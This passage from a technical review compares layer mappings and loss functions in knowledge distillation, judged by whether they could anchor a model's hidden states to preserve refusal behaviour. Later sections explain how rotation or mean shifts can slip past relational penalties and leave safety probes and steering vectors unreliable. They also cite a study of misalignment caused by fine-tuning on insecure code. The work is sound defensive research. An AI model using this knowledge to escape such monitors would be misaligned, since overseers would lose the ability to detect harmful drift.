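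Yu, Wen and Mou (2025), in *Revisiting Intermediate-Layer Matching in Knowledge Distillation*, found a similar pattern, though in their tests matching usually still helped. They cut BERT to three layers and trained it with and without a hidden-state loss. On MNLI, the loss raised accuracy from 63.2% to 72.5% for students with random starting weights and from 77.4% to 79.7% for students with copied weights. For English-to-Romanian translation with T5, another transformer, the loss raised the score from 8.0 to 18.1 with random weights, but only from 22.4 to 22.7 with copied ones.

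Intermediate-layer matching clearly failed on one task, turning structured data into sentences, where it lowered a randomly initialised student's score from 38.8 to 32.6. Yu and colleagues suspect overfitting.

Matching can also harm a student that has already learned its own features. Jiao and colleagues put the small network they had pre-trained without a teacher through TinyBERT's task stage, but left out the enlarged dataset. The network's MNLI score rose from 75.9 to 79.2, but its CoLA score fell from 19.5 to 12.4. They conjecture that matching disrupted the network's features because they did not correspond to BERT's, and that only the enlarged dataset gave the student enough examples to recover.

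### Tests on larger models

The BERT results don't transfer straightforwardly to models that generate text. Guigon, Dixon and Sander (2026), in *A Study on Hidden Layer Distillation for Large Language Model Pre-Training*, ran the most careful test so far, at Google DeepMind. They pre-trained students of 123 million and 735 million parameters from random weights, on up to 168 billion tokens, with a teacher of 3.4 billion parameters. Every method had the same computing budget. In one method, the student learned to match the teacher's middle layer first and its outputs afterwards, as in FitNets. In another, it learned to match both together.

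Joint matching did no better than output distillation. Matching the middle layer first lowered perplexity in every configuration. The reduction was largest where output distillation was poorly tuned, and at the best settings it was only about 0.5% for the smaller student and 0.2% for the larger. No method was consistently best on six other benchmarks. Guigon and colleagues suggest that early matching may simply give the student a better starting point, which is also how Romero and colleagues explained the benefit of hints in 2014.

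Guigon and colleagues offer several reasons for the conflict with earlier work. Many earlier comparisons gave layer matching more computing power than the output-only baseline, or tuned it more carefully. Most also used BERT-like models that were already pre-trained. They acknowledge that their own design may have been too simple, since they stored the activations of only one teacher layer.

The number of layers removed to make the student also seems to matter. In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024), Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues at NVIDIA removed parts of a 15-billion-parameter model and used distillation to retrain what remained. Their main students, of about 8 and 4 billion parameters, were narrower than the teacher but kept all 32 layers. Intermediate-layer losses did not improve these students, so the team matched only the teacher's outputs.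 They recommend adding intermediate-layer losses only when a substantial share of the layers has been removed. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), which compresses a Polish language model, follows the same recipe and omits these losses.

Internal losses can still help when the student has far fewer layers than the teacher. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) reports an experiment with the 36-layer Qwen3-8B as the teacher and students built from 9, 18 or 24 of its layers. At every size, students trained to match the teacher's hidden states as well as its outputs scored 2–3% higher on a multiple-choice test of common sense than students trained to match outputs alone.

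A model in further training has the same number of layers as its reference. On this evidence, we should not expect an internal anchor to make it more accurate than an output anchor would, so the case for an internal anchor has to rest on some other benefit.

### Accuracy and resemblance

The ablations show that internal losses can help a small student recover accuracy, especially when it has lost many layers or starts from poor weights and has plenty of data. They don't show that the student resembles its teacher in other respects. Two models that each answer 90% of questions correctly can disagree on 20% of them if their mistakes fall on different questions. In *Beyond Preserved Accuracy*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) therefore proposed measuring a compressed model's "loyalty", meaning how closely its labels and probabilities match the original's. Neither Sanh and colleagues nor Jiao and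 colleagues reported such a measure or checked whether their students' hidden states still resembled the teacher's at the end of training.

Some evidence suggests that hidden states carry more than the ability to do well on a training task. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) studied small Pythia language models that differed only in the random seed of their pre-training. After identical fine-tuning, some were much better than others at answering new questions that combine two separately learned facts. One weak model answered 22% of these correctly. Keeping its layer-10 hidden states close to their original values during fine-tuning raised this to 26%, and matching them to a strong model's raised it to 40%. But at shallow layers, or with a weight of 0.5 or more on the matching loss, the models did worse than the controls.

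So an internal loss can pass on a tendency to generalise in a particular way, at least when that tendency is a skill. The BERT ablations could not show whether it can also pass on a disposition such as refusing harmful requests, because their teachers did not refuse requests. A direct test would use a teacher that does, train students with and without the internal loss, and count their refusals on requests outside the matching data.

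## Does it matter which layers are matched?

A student usually has fewer layers than its teacher, so intermediate-layer matching needs a rule for pairing them. Jiao and colleagues write the layer mapping as a function g, where student layer m learns from teacher layer g(m). For a teacher with N layers and a student with M, researchers have tried six main kinds of mapping:

- **uniform**: evenly spaced teacher layers, g(m) = m × N/M
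- **top**: the teacher's last M layers, g(m) = m + N − M
- **bottom**: the teacher's first M layers, g(m) = m
- **last-layer**: one comparison only, between the final layers of the two networks
- **random**: teacher layers drawn or ordered by chance
- **learned**: pairings, or weighted mixtures of them, that training works out for itself

With a 12-layer teacher and a four-layer student, the uniform mapping uses teacher layers 3, 6, 9 and 12, the top mapping uses 9 to 12, and the bottom mapping uses 1 to 4.

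The uniform mapping is the intuitive choice because each student layer copies a teacher layer at about the same relative depth. Engineers still use this approach. For example, *GoiBERT* (2026), which compresses a Vietnamese language model from 12 layers to 10, leaves out teacher layers 3 and 9 and keeps the others in order.

### TinyBERT's comparison

Jiao and colleagues trained their four-layer student with three of these mappings. They left the average for the top mapping blank, but we can calculate it from the four scores.

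| Mapping | MNLI (two sets) | MRPC | CoLA | Average | Average without CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 82.8, 82.9 | 85.8 | 50.8 | 75.6 | 83.8 |
| Bottom | 80.6, 81.3 | 84.6 | 38.5 | 71.3 | 82.2 |
| Top | 81.7, 82.3 | 83.6 | 35.9 | 70.9 | 82.5 |

The uniform mapping scored highest on every task, by more than 4 points on average. But about three-quarters of that lead comes from CoLA, the grammar test. Without CoLA, the lead is 1.3 to 1.7 points.

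CoLA scores seem to react strongly to almost any change in TinyBERT's training. When Jiao and colleagues skipped the general stage, the CoLA score fell by 10 points and the MNLI scores by only 0.3. Yu and colleagues therefore leave CoLA out when they cite the TinyBERT comparison. That is sensible when estimating the typical effect of a mapping, but the student with the top mapping did get much worse at judging grammar. An anchor has to protect fragile abilities as well as robust ones, and refusal may be fragile.

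Jiao and colleagues also infer that different tasks depend on different teacher layers, because the top mapping did better than the bottom one on MNLI but worse on MRPC and CoLA. The evidence is weak, because the differences on MNLI and MRPC are only about a point and MRPC has fewer than 4,000 training examples.

### Matching a single layer

In *MiniLM*, Wang and colleagues avoided the mapping problem by matching only the last layer of each network. To test whether this hurt performance, they used the same attention-based loss to train some students on the last layer alone and others on every layer, with TinyBERT's uniform mapping. The scores below are averages over a question-answering test and two GLUE tasks, with four fine-tuning runs for each.

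| Student | Last layer only | Every layer, uniform mapping |
|---|---|---|
| 6 layers | 81.9 | 81.3 |
| 4 layers | 80.0 | 79.0 |
| 3 layers | 78.1 | 77.0 |

Matching more layers made the students slightly worse, and the effect was larger for shallower students. One possible reason is that a three-layer student has to do in one layer what its teacher does in four. Matching every layer constrains the student's intermediate representations as well as its final one, so the student has less freedom in how it computes the result than when only the last layer is matched.

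Matching a teacher layer before the last one sometimes works better. In *MINILMv2*, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2020) trained six-layer students to match single layers of several teachers. The last layer worked best for the 12-layer BERT-base. For teachers with 24 layers, a slightly earlier one did better: layer 21 for two versions of BERT-large, and layer 19 for RoBERTa-large and the multilingual XLM-R-large. In a separate test with a 12-layer student and the original MiniLM loss, matching an upper-middle teacher layer instead of the last raised the average score from 85.0 to 85.7. In every case, the student's last layer was the one trained to match the teacher.

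Ko and colleagues' work on overfitting also favoured the last layer. They compared last-layer, uniform and learned mappings over 20 runs on each of four GLUE tasks. The last-layer mapping scored highest on all four and varied least between runs. It beat even the learned mapping, which should have corrected any poor pairing of layers. Ko and colleagues conclude that the main problem is matching intermediate layers at all during fine-tuning, rather than pairing them badly. The differences between mappings shrank when the dataset was larger and the student had its own pre-training.

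Results on newer models are mixed. *SRA* (2026) distilled Qwen1.5-1.8B into a 120-million-parameter GPT-2 and found that performance fell consistently as more layers were matched. It attributes this to differences in how the two architectures represent text, which add a mismatch with each extra layer. *DistillLens* (2026) chose to match five intermediate layers. Students matched on the first five, the last five or five spaced-out layers all outperformed a student trained without intermediate matching, and the spaced-out layers worked best.

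### Random and learned mappings

Randomly changing which teacher layer each student layer is matched to tests whether a fixed correspondence matters. In *RAIL-KD*, Haidar, Anchuri and colleagues (2021) redrew the mapping at every pass through the data, picking five of the teacher's 11 intermediate layers at random, sorting them by depth and matching them to the student's five. With BERT-base as the teacher, these students averaged 83.2 on GLUE's development sets, compared with 82.5 for a fixed mapping, 82.7 for a learned one and 81.9 for output matching alone. On the test sets, the random mapping led the other two mappings by only 0.2 to 0.3 points. The random draws did no harm, and Haidar and colleagues think they helped by acting as regularisation.

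Learned mappings come in several forms. One version measures the distance dᵢⱼ between every teacher layer i and every student layer j, and chooses weights wᵢⱼ that make the average distance as small as possible while giving every layer a share:

L = Σ wᵢⱼ dᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼ

This is the earth mover's distance, named after the least work needed to turn one pile of earth into another. Another version compares each student layer with a weighted average of all the teacher's layers and learns the weights. Haidar and colleagues examined those weights and found most of them concentrated on a few of the teacher's top layers. Even for the student's first and second layers, most of the weight was on the teacher's last layer rather than its early ones.

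Choosing the layer pairing that minimises the distance would be risky in an anchor. It would tend to favour pairs that already agreed, so the penalty could fall without the model moving closer to its reference.

He, Shi and colleagues (2021) made the largest comparison of mappings in *Distiller*, running more than 1,300 randomly chosen combinations of mapping, loss, data augmentation and models. For each task, they list the five best combinations for distilling BERT-base into a four-layer TinyBERT. On MNLI, the best runs with uniform and learned mappings tied at 81.7. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, the best runs with uniform and top mappings tied at 87.4. On CoLA, the best scores were 22.3 with a learned mapping, 21.1 with a top mapping and 21.0 with a uniform one.

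These lists contain only the best results, so they show that each mapping can work well with the right loss, not that the mapping makes little difference in a typical run. Across all the runs, He and colleagues found that the choice of intermediate loss had the largest effect of any single factor, and that the loss and the mapping were the most important pair. The starting weights also help explain the small differences on CoLA. The student was a TinyBERT that had already been through general distillation with a uniform mapping, so there was less for the new mappings to change.

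Some researchers still find that one mapping works clearly better than others. In *CompoDistill* (2025), which distils the attention of models that handle both images and text, matching layers in groups worked better than uniform sampling or pairing each student layer with the closest available teacher layer. The best mapping may therefore depend on the type of model and on what the loss compares.

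### Matching the layers in reverse

Yu and colleagues tested whether layer mapping matters by reversing it, so that the student's first layer copied a late teacher layer and its last layer copied an early one.

They used 12-layer BERT-base teachers for four classification tasks, BART-large for DART (a dataset for turning structured data into sentences), and T5-base for English-to-Romanian translation. BART and T5 have one stack of layers that reads the input and another that writes the output, with 12 layers in each stack here. The students had the teacher's architecture but only three layers per stack. They learned from the teacher's outputs and hidden states together, under one of four mappings:

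- forward: evenly spaced teacher layers in their normal order
- reverse: lower student layers matched to upper teacher layers
- all-to-one: every student layer matched to the teacher's middle layer
- random: the layers used in forward matching, shuffled once and then kept in that order, with results averaged over five seeds

A fifth group matched only outputs. In each group, some students started with random weights and others with copied ones. The table gives accuracy on MNLI and, for translation, BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference translation.

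| Mapping | MNLI, random weights | MNLI, copied weights | Translation, random weights | Translation, copied weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 77.4 | 8.0 | 22.4 |
| Forward | 72.5 | 79.7 | 18.1 | 22.7 |
| Reverse | 69.3 | 79.2 | 17.2 | 21.6 |
| All-to-one | 74.0 | 79.4 | 17.2 | 21.9 |
| Random | 71.2 | 79.3 | 16.7 | 22.0 |

On MNLI, reverse matching gave about two-thirds of the benefit of forward matching when students started from random weights, and about four-fifths when they started from copied weights. With random weights, matching every student layer to the same teacher layer worked best. Yu and colleagues conclude that the choice of mapping "does not matter (much)".

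On DART, forward matching hurt students with random starting weights. The other three mappings hurt them almost as much, and all four scores fell within 1.3 points of each other. These results are an exception to the claim that layer matching helps, but they are consistent with the claim that mappings perform alike. With copied weights, all four mappings raised the score, from 46.3 to between 47.1 and 48.5, and the reverse mapping did best.

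The starting weights mattered far more than the mapping. Copying weights raised an unmatched student's MNLI accuracy by 14.2 points, while the widest gap between two mappings was 4.7 points. In *How to Distill your BERT*, Wang and colleagues report that the choice of which layers to copy changed QNLI accuracy by as much as 17.8 points.

### Why a reversed mapping can work

Yu and colleagues explain their result geometrically. Let s be a student layer's hidden state, and let t₁ and t₂ be the hidden states of two teacher layers for the same input. If the student moves a small fraction η of the way towards t₁, half its squared distance to t₂ changes by approximately

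−η (t₁ − s) · (t₂ − s)

The dot product is positive when the angle at s between the two teacher layers is acute. In that case, moving towards one teacher layer also brings the student closer to the other. Yu and colleagues measured these angles on MNLI and the translation task and found them mostly acute with both kinds of starting weights, so the student moved in roughly the same direction whichever teacher layer it was matched to.

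This explains the similarity between mappings, but not why the shared direction helps. It also suggests that the benefit in compression may not come from copying each layer's function. A student whose early layers imitate late teacher layers can hardly be reproducing the teacher's sequence of steps, yet it gets much of the same improvement. The matching loss may instead help by giving every layer a direct and informative training signal. That would fit Subramaniam and colleagues' earlier finding that imitating even an untrained network can help a student learn.

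An anchor needs more than this, because a general improvement in training is no substitute for keeping the computation behind a refusal.

### Where the order still matters

The phrase "does not matter (much)" fairly summarizes the three-layer students' MNLI results, but the choice of layers mattered more in some other settings. With copied weights on SST-2, a sentiment task, forward matching raised accuracy from 88.7% to 92.3%, while reverse matching raised it only to 89.6%. In translation with copied weights, forward matching helped slightly, while the other three mappings made the student worse than no layer matching.

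The pattern also changes with depth. Yu and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with deeper students, all starting from copied weights. These are their MNLI accuracies, for a teacher that scored 84.5:

| Student depth | No layer matching | Forward | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers | 77.4 | 79.7 | 79.2 |
| 6 layers | 82.1 | 83.5 | 82.1 |
| 9 layers | 84.2 | 84.1 | 83.2 |

At six layers, forward matching still added 1.4 points, but reverse matching added nothing, and the all-to-one and random mappings added only 0.2. At nine layers, forward matching no longer helped and reverse matching lowered the score by a point. This is partly a ceiling effect, since the nine-layer student trained without matching was already within 0.3 points of its teacher. The translation results show a similar pattern, although on DART both forward and reverse matching still helped at nine layers. The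 differences are small, and Yu and colleagues don't report how much these scores vary between runs.

On balance, the early papers overstated how much the choice of layer mapping matters, at least for shallow students with a lot to learn. The large gap between mappings in TinyBERT came mostly from one sensitive task, and random mappings can perform as well as carefully chosen ones. The evidence that the choice doesn't matter is weakest for students that start with the teacher's weights and keep most of its layers, and these students most resemble an anchored model.

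### What is left to choose in an anchor

An anchored model has the same layers as its reference, so each layer pairs with the reference layer of the same number. *GoiBERT* pairs layers this way in compression when its student and teacher both have 12 layers. The remaining choice is which layers to constrain, and how tightly. The matching loss then has a separate weight for each layer, possibly zero, instead of the single weight λ.

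Strange layer mappings that work in distillation probably won't work for anchoring. Different teacher layers pull a student in similar directions when the student is far from all of them. An anchored model starts out identical to its reference, so the correct mapping gives a penalty of zero at the first step. A reversed mapping would immediately give a large penalty and push the model away from the behaviour its developers had approved.

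Compression studies offer some guidance on how to weight the layers, and most of it favours constraining one layer near the top. But researchers chose that layer because it made students accurate, and an anchor on the last hidden state may add little to output matching. The model computes its logits directly from that state, so if the output matrix stays fixed, two models with the same final hidden state give the same probabilities. The reason for considering an internal anchor was to constrain how the model reaches its answer, and this penalty would barely do that.

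Constraining only a lower layer leaves the later layers free to change, which Ojha and colleagues suspected was the weakness of middle-layer matching. Anchoring the model at several depths would address this, but it would also restrict more of what the model can learn. Experiments that copy activations from an aligned model into another, at one layer or at all of them, indicate where the constraint is needed more directly than GLUE accuracy does.

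## Should the loss compare the vectors themselves or the relations among them?

Most of the losses described so far compare each token's vector in a student layer directly with the same token's vector in the paired teacher layer. Another kind of loss compares only how the tokens of a passage relate to each other within each network. If "river" and "bank" have similar vectors in the teacher, they should have similar vectors in the student, even if the student's vectors don't match the teacher's. MiniLM and its successor MiniLMv2 are the best-known language models trained this way.

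### How MiniLM compares two attention layers

Wang and colleagues wanted to train BERT students of any width without the trainable matrix that TinyBERT uses to convert hidden states. They compare only the last layer of each network, in four steps:

1. Both networks read the same passage.
2. The first loss, L_AT, compares each head's attention weights, softmax(QKᵀ/√dₖ). It is the KL divergence from the teacher's weights to the student's, averaged over tokens and heads.
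3. Each head also gets a value relation, a matrix that compares the value vectors with each other: VR = softmax(VVᵀ/√dₖ). The second loss, L_VR, is the average KL divergence between the rows of the two value relations.
4. The student trains on the sum, L_AT + L_VR.

The value relation captures differences that the first loss misses, because two heads with identical attention weights can still move different information if their values differ.

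Like TinyBERT's attention loss, neither of these needs a projector, because a dot product is a single number however wide the vectors are. A head's value relation is the same size whether its value vectors contain 64 numbers, as in BERT-base, or 32, as in a student half as wide. But the student must have as many heads as the teacher.

MiniLM's two distillation losses depend only on the last layer's queries, keys and values. They don't train the student to match the teacher's outputs or hidden states, and they give no training signal to that layer's feed-forward block or anything after it. Fine-tuning on each task has to train those parts, which works in compression because fine-tuning comes next anyway.

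### What the value relations contributed

The ablation used a student with six layers and hidden states of 384 numbers. On SQuAD 2.0, the model has to find the answer to a question in a passage or indicate that the passage doesn't contain one. Each score is the average of four fine-tuning runs.

| Last-layer losses | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights and value relations | 72.4 | 82.2 | 91.0 |
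| Attention weights, squared error on values | 71.4 | 82.0 | 90.8 |
| Attention weights only | 71.0 | 80.9 | 89.9 |

Matching the values clearly helped, but the evidence that relations are the best way to match them is weaker. On MNLI and SST-2, squared error achieved more than four-fifths of the gain from value relations. The gap was sizeable only on SQuAD, at 1 point. Students with three and four layers show a similar pattern, with relations ahead by 0.7 and 1.1 points on SQuAD and by at most 0.4 elsewhere. The squared-error student also needed a trainable matrix to widen its values, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the loss from that of the matrix.

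Wang and colleagues also trained the same student by output distillation, with the same data and settings, and it scored 67.9 on SQuAD. When they trained it with their version of TinyBERT's method, it scored 71.6. So matching internals at all made more difference than whether the loss compared relations or vectors, at least for students that start from random weights.

They then tried relations between hidden states instead of between values. The results were unstable from one teacher to another, and they report no scores. This is unfortunate, because most proposed anchors compare hidden states. They don't explain the instability, but the reason may be that a few coordinates of the residual stream often have enormous values. Dot products between whole hidden states would then depend mostly on those coordinates, and the softmax would exaggerate the differences. Teachers with different large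 coordinates would give very different targets.

### MiniLMv2 and its relation heads

In MiniLMv2, Wang and colleagues apply the value-relation idea to queries and keys as well. For X standing for the queries, the keys or the values, the relation is

R = softmax(XXᵀ / √dᵣ)

where dᵣ is the length of the vectors being compared. The student matches three of these matrices: query–query, key–key and value–value. Six other pairings are possible, including the query–key relation that ordinary attention uses, but computing them all takes more time.

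The method also removes the requirement that the two networks have equal numbers of heads. It joins a token's queries from all the attention heads into one long vector, then cuts that vector into as many equal pieces as the designer wants. Each piece is a relation head and can include numbers from two of the original heads. BERT-base has 12 attention heads with queries of 64 numbers, so its joined vector has 768 numbers and can be cut into 48 pieces of 16. A student's vector of 384 numbers can be cut into 48 pieces of 8. Both networks then have 48 relation matrices of the same size.

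With 12 relation heads, the six-layer student scored 72.8 on SQuAD. Removing the query, key or value relation lowered the score to 71.6, 71.9 or 71.5 respectively, so each contributed about equally. The new relations were a small improvement over MiniLM's original pair of losses, with which the student scored 72.4. Adding the six remaining relations helped students of BERT teachers slightly, but lowered the SQuAD score of students of RoBERTa-large by 0.4 points.

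More relation heads gave somewhat better students. Going from 6 heads to 48 raised the SQuAD score from 71.9 to 73.0 with a BERT-base teacher, and from 74.5 to 75.7 with RoBERTa-base. Wang and colleagues attribute this to finer-grained information, but more heads also make the loss stricter. With a single head, rotating all 768 numbers together would leave the relation unchanged, while with 48 heads only rotations within each group of 16 do. The slight improvement under a stricter loss is some evidence that tolerating rotations isn't valuable in itself.

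Grammar was again the weak point. A six-layer, 768-wide MiniLMv2 student nearly equalled its teacher, BERT-base, on SQuAD (76.3 against 76.8), but scored 52.5 against 58.9 on CoLA, which tests grammatical judgment. A network of the same size given ordinary pre-training without a teacher scored 53.5 on CoLA, so matching relations gave no advantage there. Wang and colleagues suggest that judging grammar takes detailed linguistic knowledge that a model acquires by predicting words.

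### What each loss ignores

Every distance is insensitive to some changes. For example, suppose a passage has two tokens whose value vectors in the teacher are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the student starts with the same vectors.

Rotating the student's vectors by 90 degrees turns them into (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Each of the four numbers is now off by 1, so the mean squared error is 1. Each vector is at right angles to its counterpart, so the cosine loss is also 1. But the two vectors still have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, so their dot products haven't changed and the relation KL is 0.

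Doubling the vectors' lengths instead gives (2, 0) and (0, 2). The mean squared error is 0.5, and the cosine loss is 0 because the directions are the same. To compare the relations, we divide the dot products by √2, since each vector has two numbers. The teacher's scores for the first token are 1/√2 and 0, which the softmax turns into weights of 67% and 33%. The student's scores are 4/√2 and 0, which become 94% and 6%. The KL divergence between the teacher's and student's weights is about 0.36.

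The table adds two more changes and a fourth loss. This loss is the squared error left after training a projector (here a 2 × 2 matrix) to undo as much of the change as it can.

| Change to the student's vectors | Squared error | Cosine | Relation KL | Squared error after projector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate both by 90° | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Double both | 0.5 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Add (1, 0) to both | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 |
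| Replace the second with a copy of the first | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.25 |

A small relation loss doesn't necessarily mean that a change is harmless. The last change is the only one that destroys information, because the network can no longer tell the tokens apart, and the only one that the projector can't undo. Yet the relation loss penalises it only about a sixth as much as doubling the vectors, which loses no information.

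The projector's zeros are partly an artefact of having so few tokens. A full matrix can map any two independent vectors in two dimensions to any two targets, and the same holds for 4,096 independent vectors in 4,096 dimensions. If an anchoring set has fewer tokens than the hidden state has dimensions, a projector could in principle hide almost any drift on that set. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (Han, 2026) similarly warns that a very flexible projector can construct the teacher's features out of unrelated ones, and the loss then measures the projector's capacity instead of the student's resemblance to the teacher.

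Projectors can also be hard to train. In compressing speech-recognition models, *CAFE* (2026) found that a squared-error loss with a learned projection stopped falling soon after training began, while a relational loss fell to about a quarter of its starting value. Even so, the relational loss improved results for some languages and worsened them for others.

That relational loss was centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which many recent studies use in place of MiniLM's relations. Let X and Y hold the two networks' vectors, one row per token, after subtracting each network's average vector. Then

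CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA runs from 0 to 1, and the loss is 1 − CKA. It ignores the first three changes in the table: rotation, uniform scaling and adding the same vector to every token. MiniLM's relation KL ignores only the first.

Han measured the contrast on real activations by rotating the layer-12 hidden states of Qwen2.5-0.5B by increasing amounts. The squared distance from the originals rose to about 700,000 per input, while the CKA loss stayed at zero. A cosine loss would also have increased under the rotation.

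*PHF* (2026), which trains a model on its own outputs, uses a loss that falls between these two options. It compares the direction in which the hidden state moves from one selected position to the next. The loss is unaffected by a constant offset or the size of each step, but it changes if only one network's hidden states are rotated.

MiniLMv2's query–query and key–key relations also don't capture how queries align with keys. For example, if a head's queries and keys are both (1, 0) and (0, 1), each token attends mostly to itself. Rotating the queries by 90 degrees while keeping the keys fixed leaves both sets of relations unchanged, but the first token now attends mostly to the second. A student trained from scratch evidently learns useful attention anyway. As a penalty on drift, though, the query–query and key–key losses would miss a change like this, while the original MiniLM loss on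 attention weights would detect it.

### Matching information instead of values

*Distiller*, the large 2021 comparison of distillation methods, also tested a more tolerant loss than any of these. The paper argues that a student needs to contain the teacher's information, and that forcing the student's activations to match the teacher's exact values is too strict, especially for a tiny student. It therefore trains the student to maximise the mutual information between their hidden states, which measures how much knowing the student's state reduces uncertainty about the teacher's.

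Mutual information is hard to compute for vectors this large, so they estimate it. A small extra network, the critic, learns to tell whether a student state and a teacher state came from the same input. The better it does this, the higher the estimate. Their loss, MI-α, has a setting α between 0 and 1 that makes the estimate steadier but adds some bias. They also prove that reducing squared error or cosine loss raises a lower bound on the mutual information, so using these older losses is a less direct way to pursue the same goal.

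He and colleagues list the five best combinations for each of nine tasks. MI-α appears in 32 of the 45 places, cross-entropy in 6, squared error in 5, and cosine and a normalised squared error in 1 each. This is a strong result for MI-α, but the search included three settings of α, which may have given it more chances to place. The margins were also small. On MNLI, the best MI-α run scored 81.7 and the best squared-error run 81.6. On SQuAD, squared error scored higher, 72.6 to 71.9.

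The result also depended on the student. Switching from squared error to MI-α raised a six-layer TinyBERT's exact-match score on SQuAD from 77.8 to 80.0, but lowered the four-layer version's from 72.7 to 71.7. We'd expect the reverse if tolerance mainly helped the smallest students. The study didn't include MiniLM's relation KL, so we can't tell from it which tolerant loss is better.

Mutual information would make a poor anchor because it stays the same under any reversible transformation of the hidden state, however complicated. If the information needed to recognise a harmful request remains somewhere in the hidden state, the loss can be low even though the model's later layers no longer use that information.

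### Rotation in an anchored model

A loss that ignores rotation makes sense when two networks have different coordinates. There is no reason to expect a student that starts from random weights to represent a concept along the same direction as its teacher, and its later layers can learn to use whatever coordinates develop. Squared error would penalise this difference even though it has no effect on what the student can do.

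An anchored model starts training with the same coordinates as its reference, and its later layers already depend on them, so rotating its hidden states can change its behavior. Suppose a model refuses when the hidden state has a large component along one direction. If training rotated the states so that harmful requests pointed in another direction, and the later layers stayed the same, the model could stop refusing them even though every relation between tokens remained intact.

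Even if the later layers rotate to compensate, probes and steering vectors could stop working because they rely on fixed directions. A probe is a simple classifier that detects a property, such as whether a request is harmful, from the hidden state's component along some direction. A steering vector is a direction that engineers add to the hidden state to change the model's behaviour. Both could fail on a model whose outputs and internal relations are exactly the same as before. This is an inference from the mathematics of the losses, and the evidence is divided on whether training rotates models enough to cause trouble.

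The most reassuring results are in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026). Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each: a chat model and a reasoning model fine-tuned on 800,000 samples. In the successors, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. But the probes' AUC, the chance that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one, was 0.88 to 0.93 on the base models and changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the successors.

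A direction can turn by 30 degrees without hurting the probe, partly because a rotation of θ multiplies the separation between the two groups by cos θ, a loss of only 13% at 30 degrees. Some of the rotation also seems to have been in directions that don't affect the probe, since the probes in the reasoning models kept 88% to 98% of the available separation, more than the angles predicted.

None of this training used a relational penalty, so the angles give a rough idea of how far models rotate when nothing resists it. A relational anchor would allow rotation without pushing the model toward it. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) also found considerable stability during pre-training. A probe fitted at step 400,000 of one 8-billion-parameter model's training still predicted the model's test performance at step 2,627,000, with an AUC of 0.74.

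But AUC measures only how well a probe ranks prompts, while a monitor also needs a threshold. On harmless prompts that sound dangerous, Tsatsos's probes at their default threshold had false-positive rates of 29% to 42% in the base models and 38% to 68% in the reasoning models. An operator who reused the probe and its threshold would have seen more false alarms.

Other probes lost accuracy. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The score of a probe fitted to the base model fell from 0.864 to 0.714. A probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792, so about half the loss came from the old probe no longer suiting the new model. The experiment can't show how much of that half was due to rotation. The reinforcement-learning checkpoints that Tsatsos examined had barely moved from their base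 models, so the amount of drift evidently varies widely between training runs.

It also varies between positions in the text. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested probes for a text's authorship before and after post-training. The probes changed little on the text's own tokens but transferred only partly at the last position, where the model forms its answer. An anchor computed mainly on prompt tokens might miss the change at the last position.

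Steering vectors may stop working even if probes still work. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found, in three model families, that the direction that best predicts a concept differs from the one that best steers it. However, *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) moved steering vectors from smaller Llama 3 models to a larger one and found that in most cases they had similar effects. If steering vectors can move between separately trained models, engineers could probably also convert old ones for a copy that had only been rotated, provided they noticed the rotation.

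A relational loss can also miss a shift in the average hidden state, which may be more worrying than a rotation. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on insecure code, which can make a model broadly misaligned. From the middle layers onwards, the model's average hidden state moved back along the line between the aligned model and the base model it was made from. CKA subtracts the average before comparing representations, so it would miss any part of this shift that was the same for every token, whereas squared error would register the whole shift.

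### Evidence that relations are enough

Some important changes do show up in the relations among vectors. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) measured the distance between a model's average hidden states for examples with and without a concept, before and after fine-tuning. Rotating all the hidden states or shifting them by the same amount doesn't change this distance, yet changes in it correlated strongly with changes in the model's behaviour. A relational penalty might therefore have prevented some of the drift.

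*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) separately measured how far the hidden states of known entities moved and how much they rearranged relative to each other. Ordinary fine-tuning moved the hidden states by a cosine distance of about 11%. Distillation from the model's earlier self held that to about 5% and also reduced the rearrangement. Because both measures fell together, the experiment doesn't show which one an anchor needs to control.

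*Beyond Output Matching* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest case for a relational loss between near-identical models. The researchers stored a model's weights in a 4-bit format and trained this compressed copy to match the original's outputs. Rounding the weights left the last layer's CKA with the original at 0.983. Output matching then lowered it to 0.740, even as accuracy recovered. CKA ignores rotation, so the drop means the relations among the vectors had changed. Adding a CKA loss restored CKA to 0.985 and raised the score on a coding benchmark from 68.9 to 70.3. In a second model, the same loss raised accuracy on competition mathematics from 68.5% to 72.3%.

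Tu and colleagues argue that tolerance is an advantage here because 4-bit rounding causes harmless shifts and rescaling of activations that squared error would penalize. This reasoning holds for compression to 4 bits, but an anchored model usually keeps its number format, so there is much less harmless distortion to tolerate. *OWLET* (2026) also starts its student and teacher from the same checkpoint, and finds that after output matching, the relations among the student's hidden states differ from those among the teacher's. To address this, it uses a cosine loss on paired hidden states, which is sensitive to rotation.

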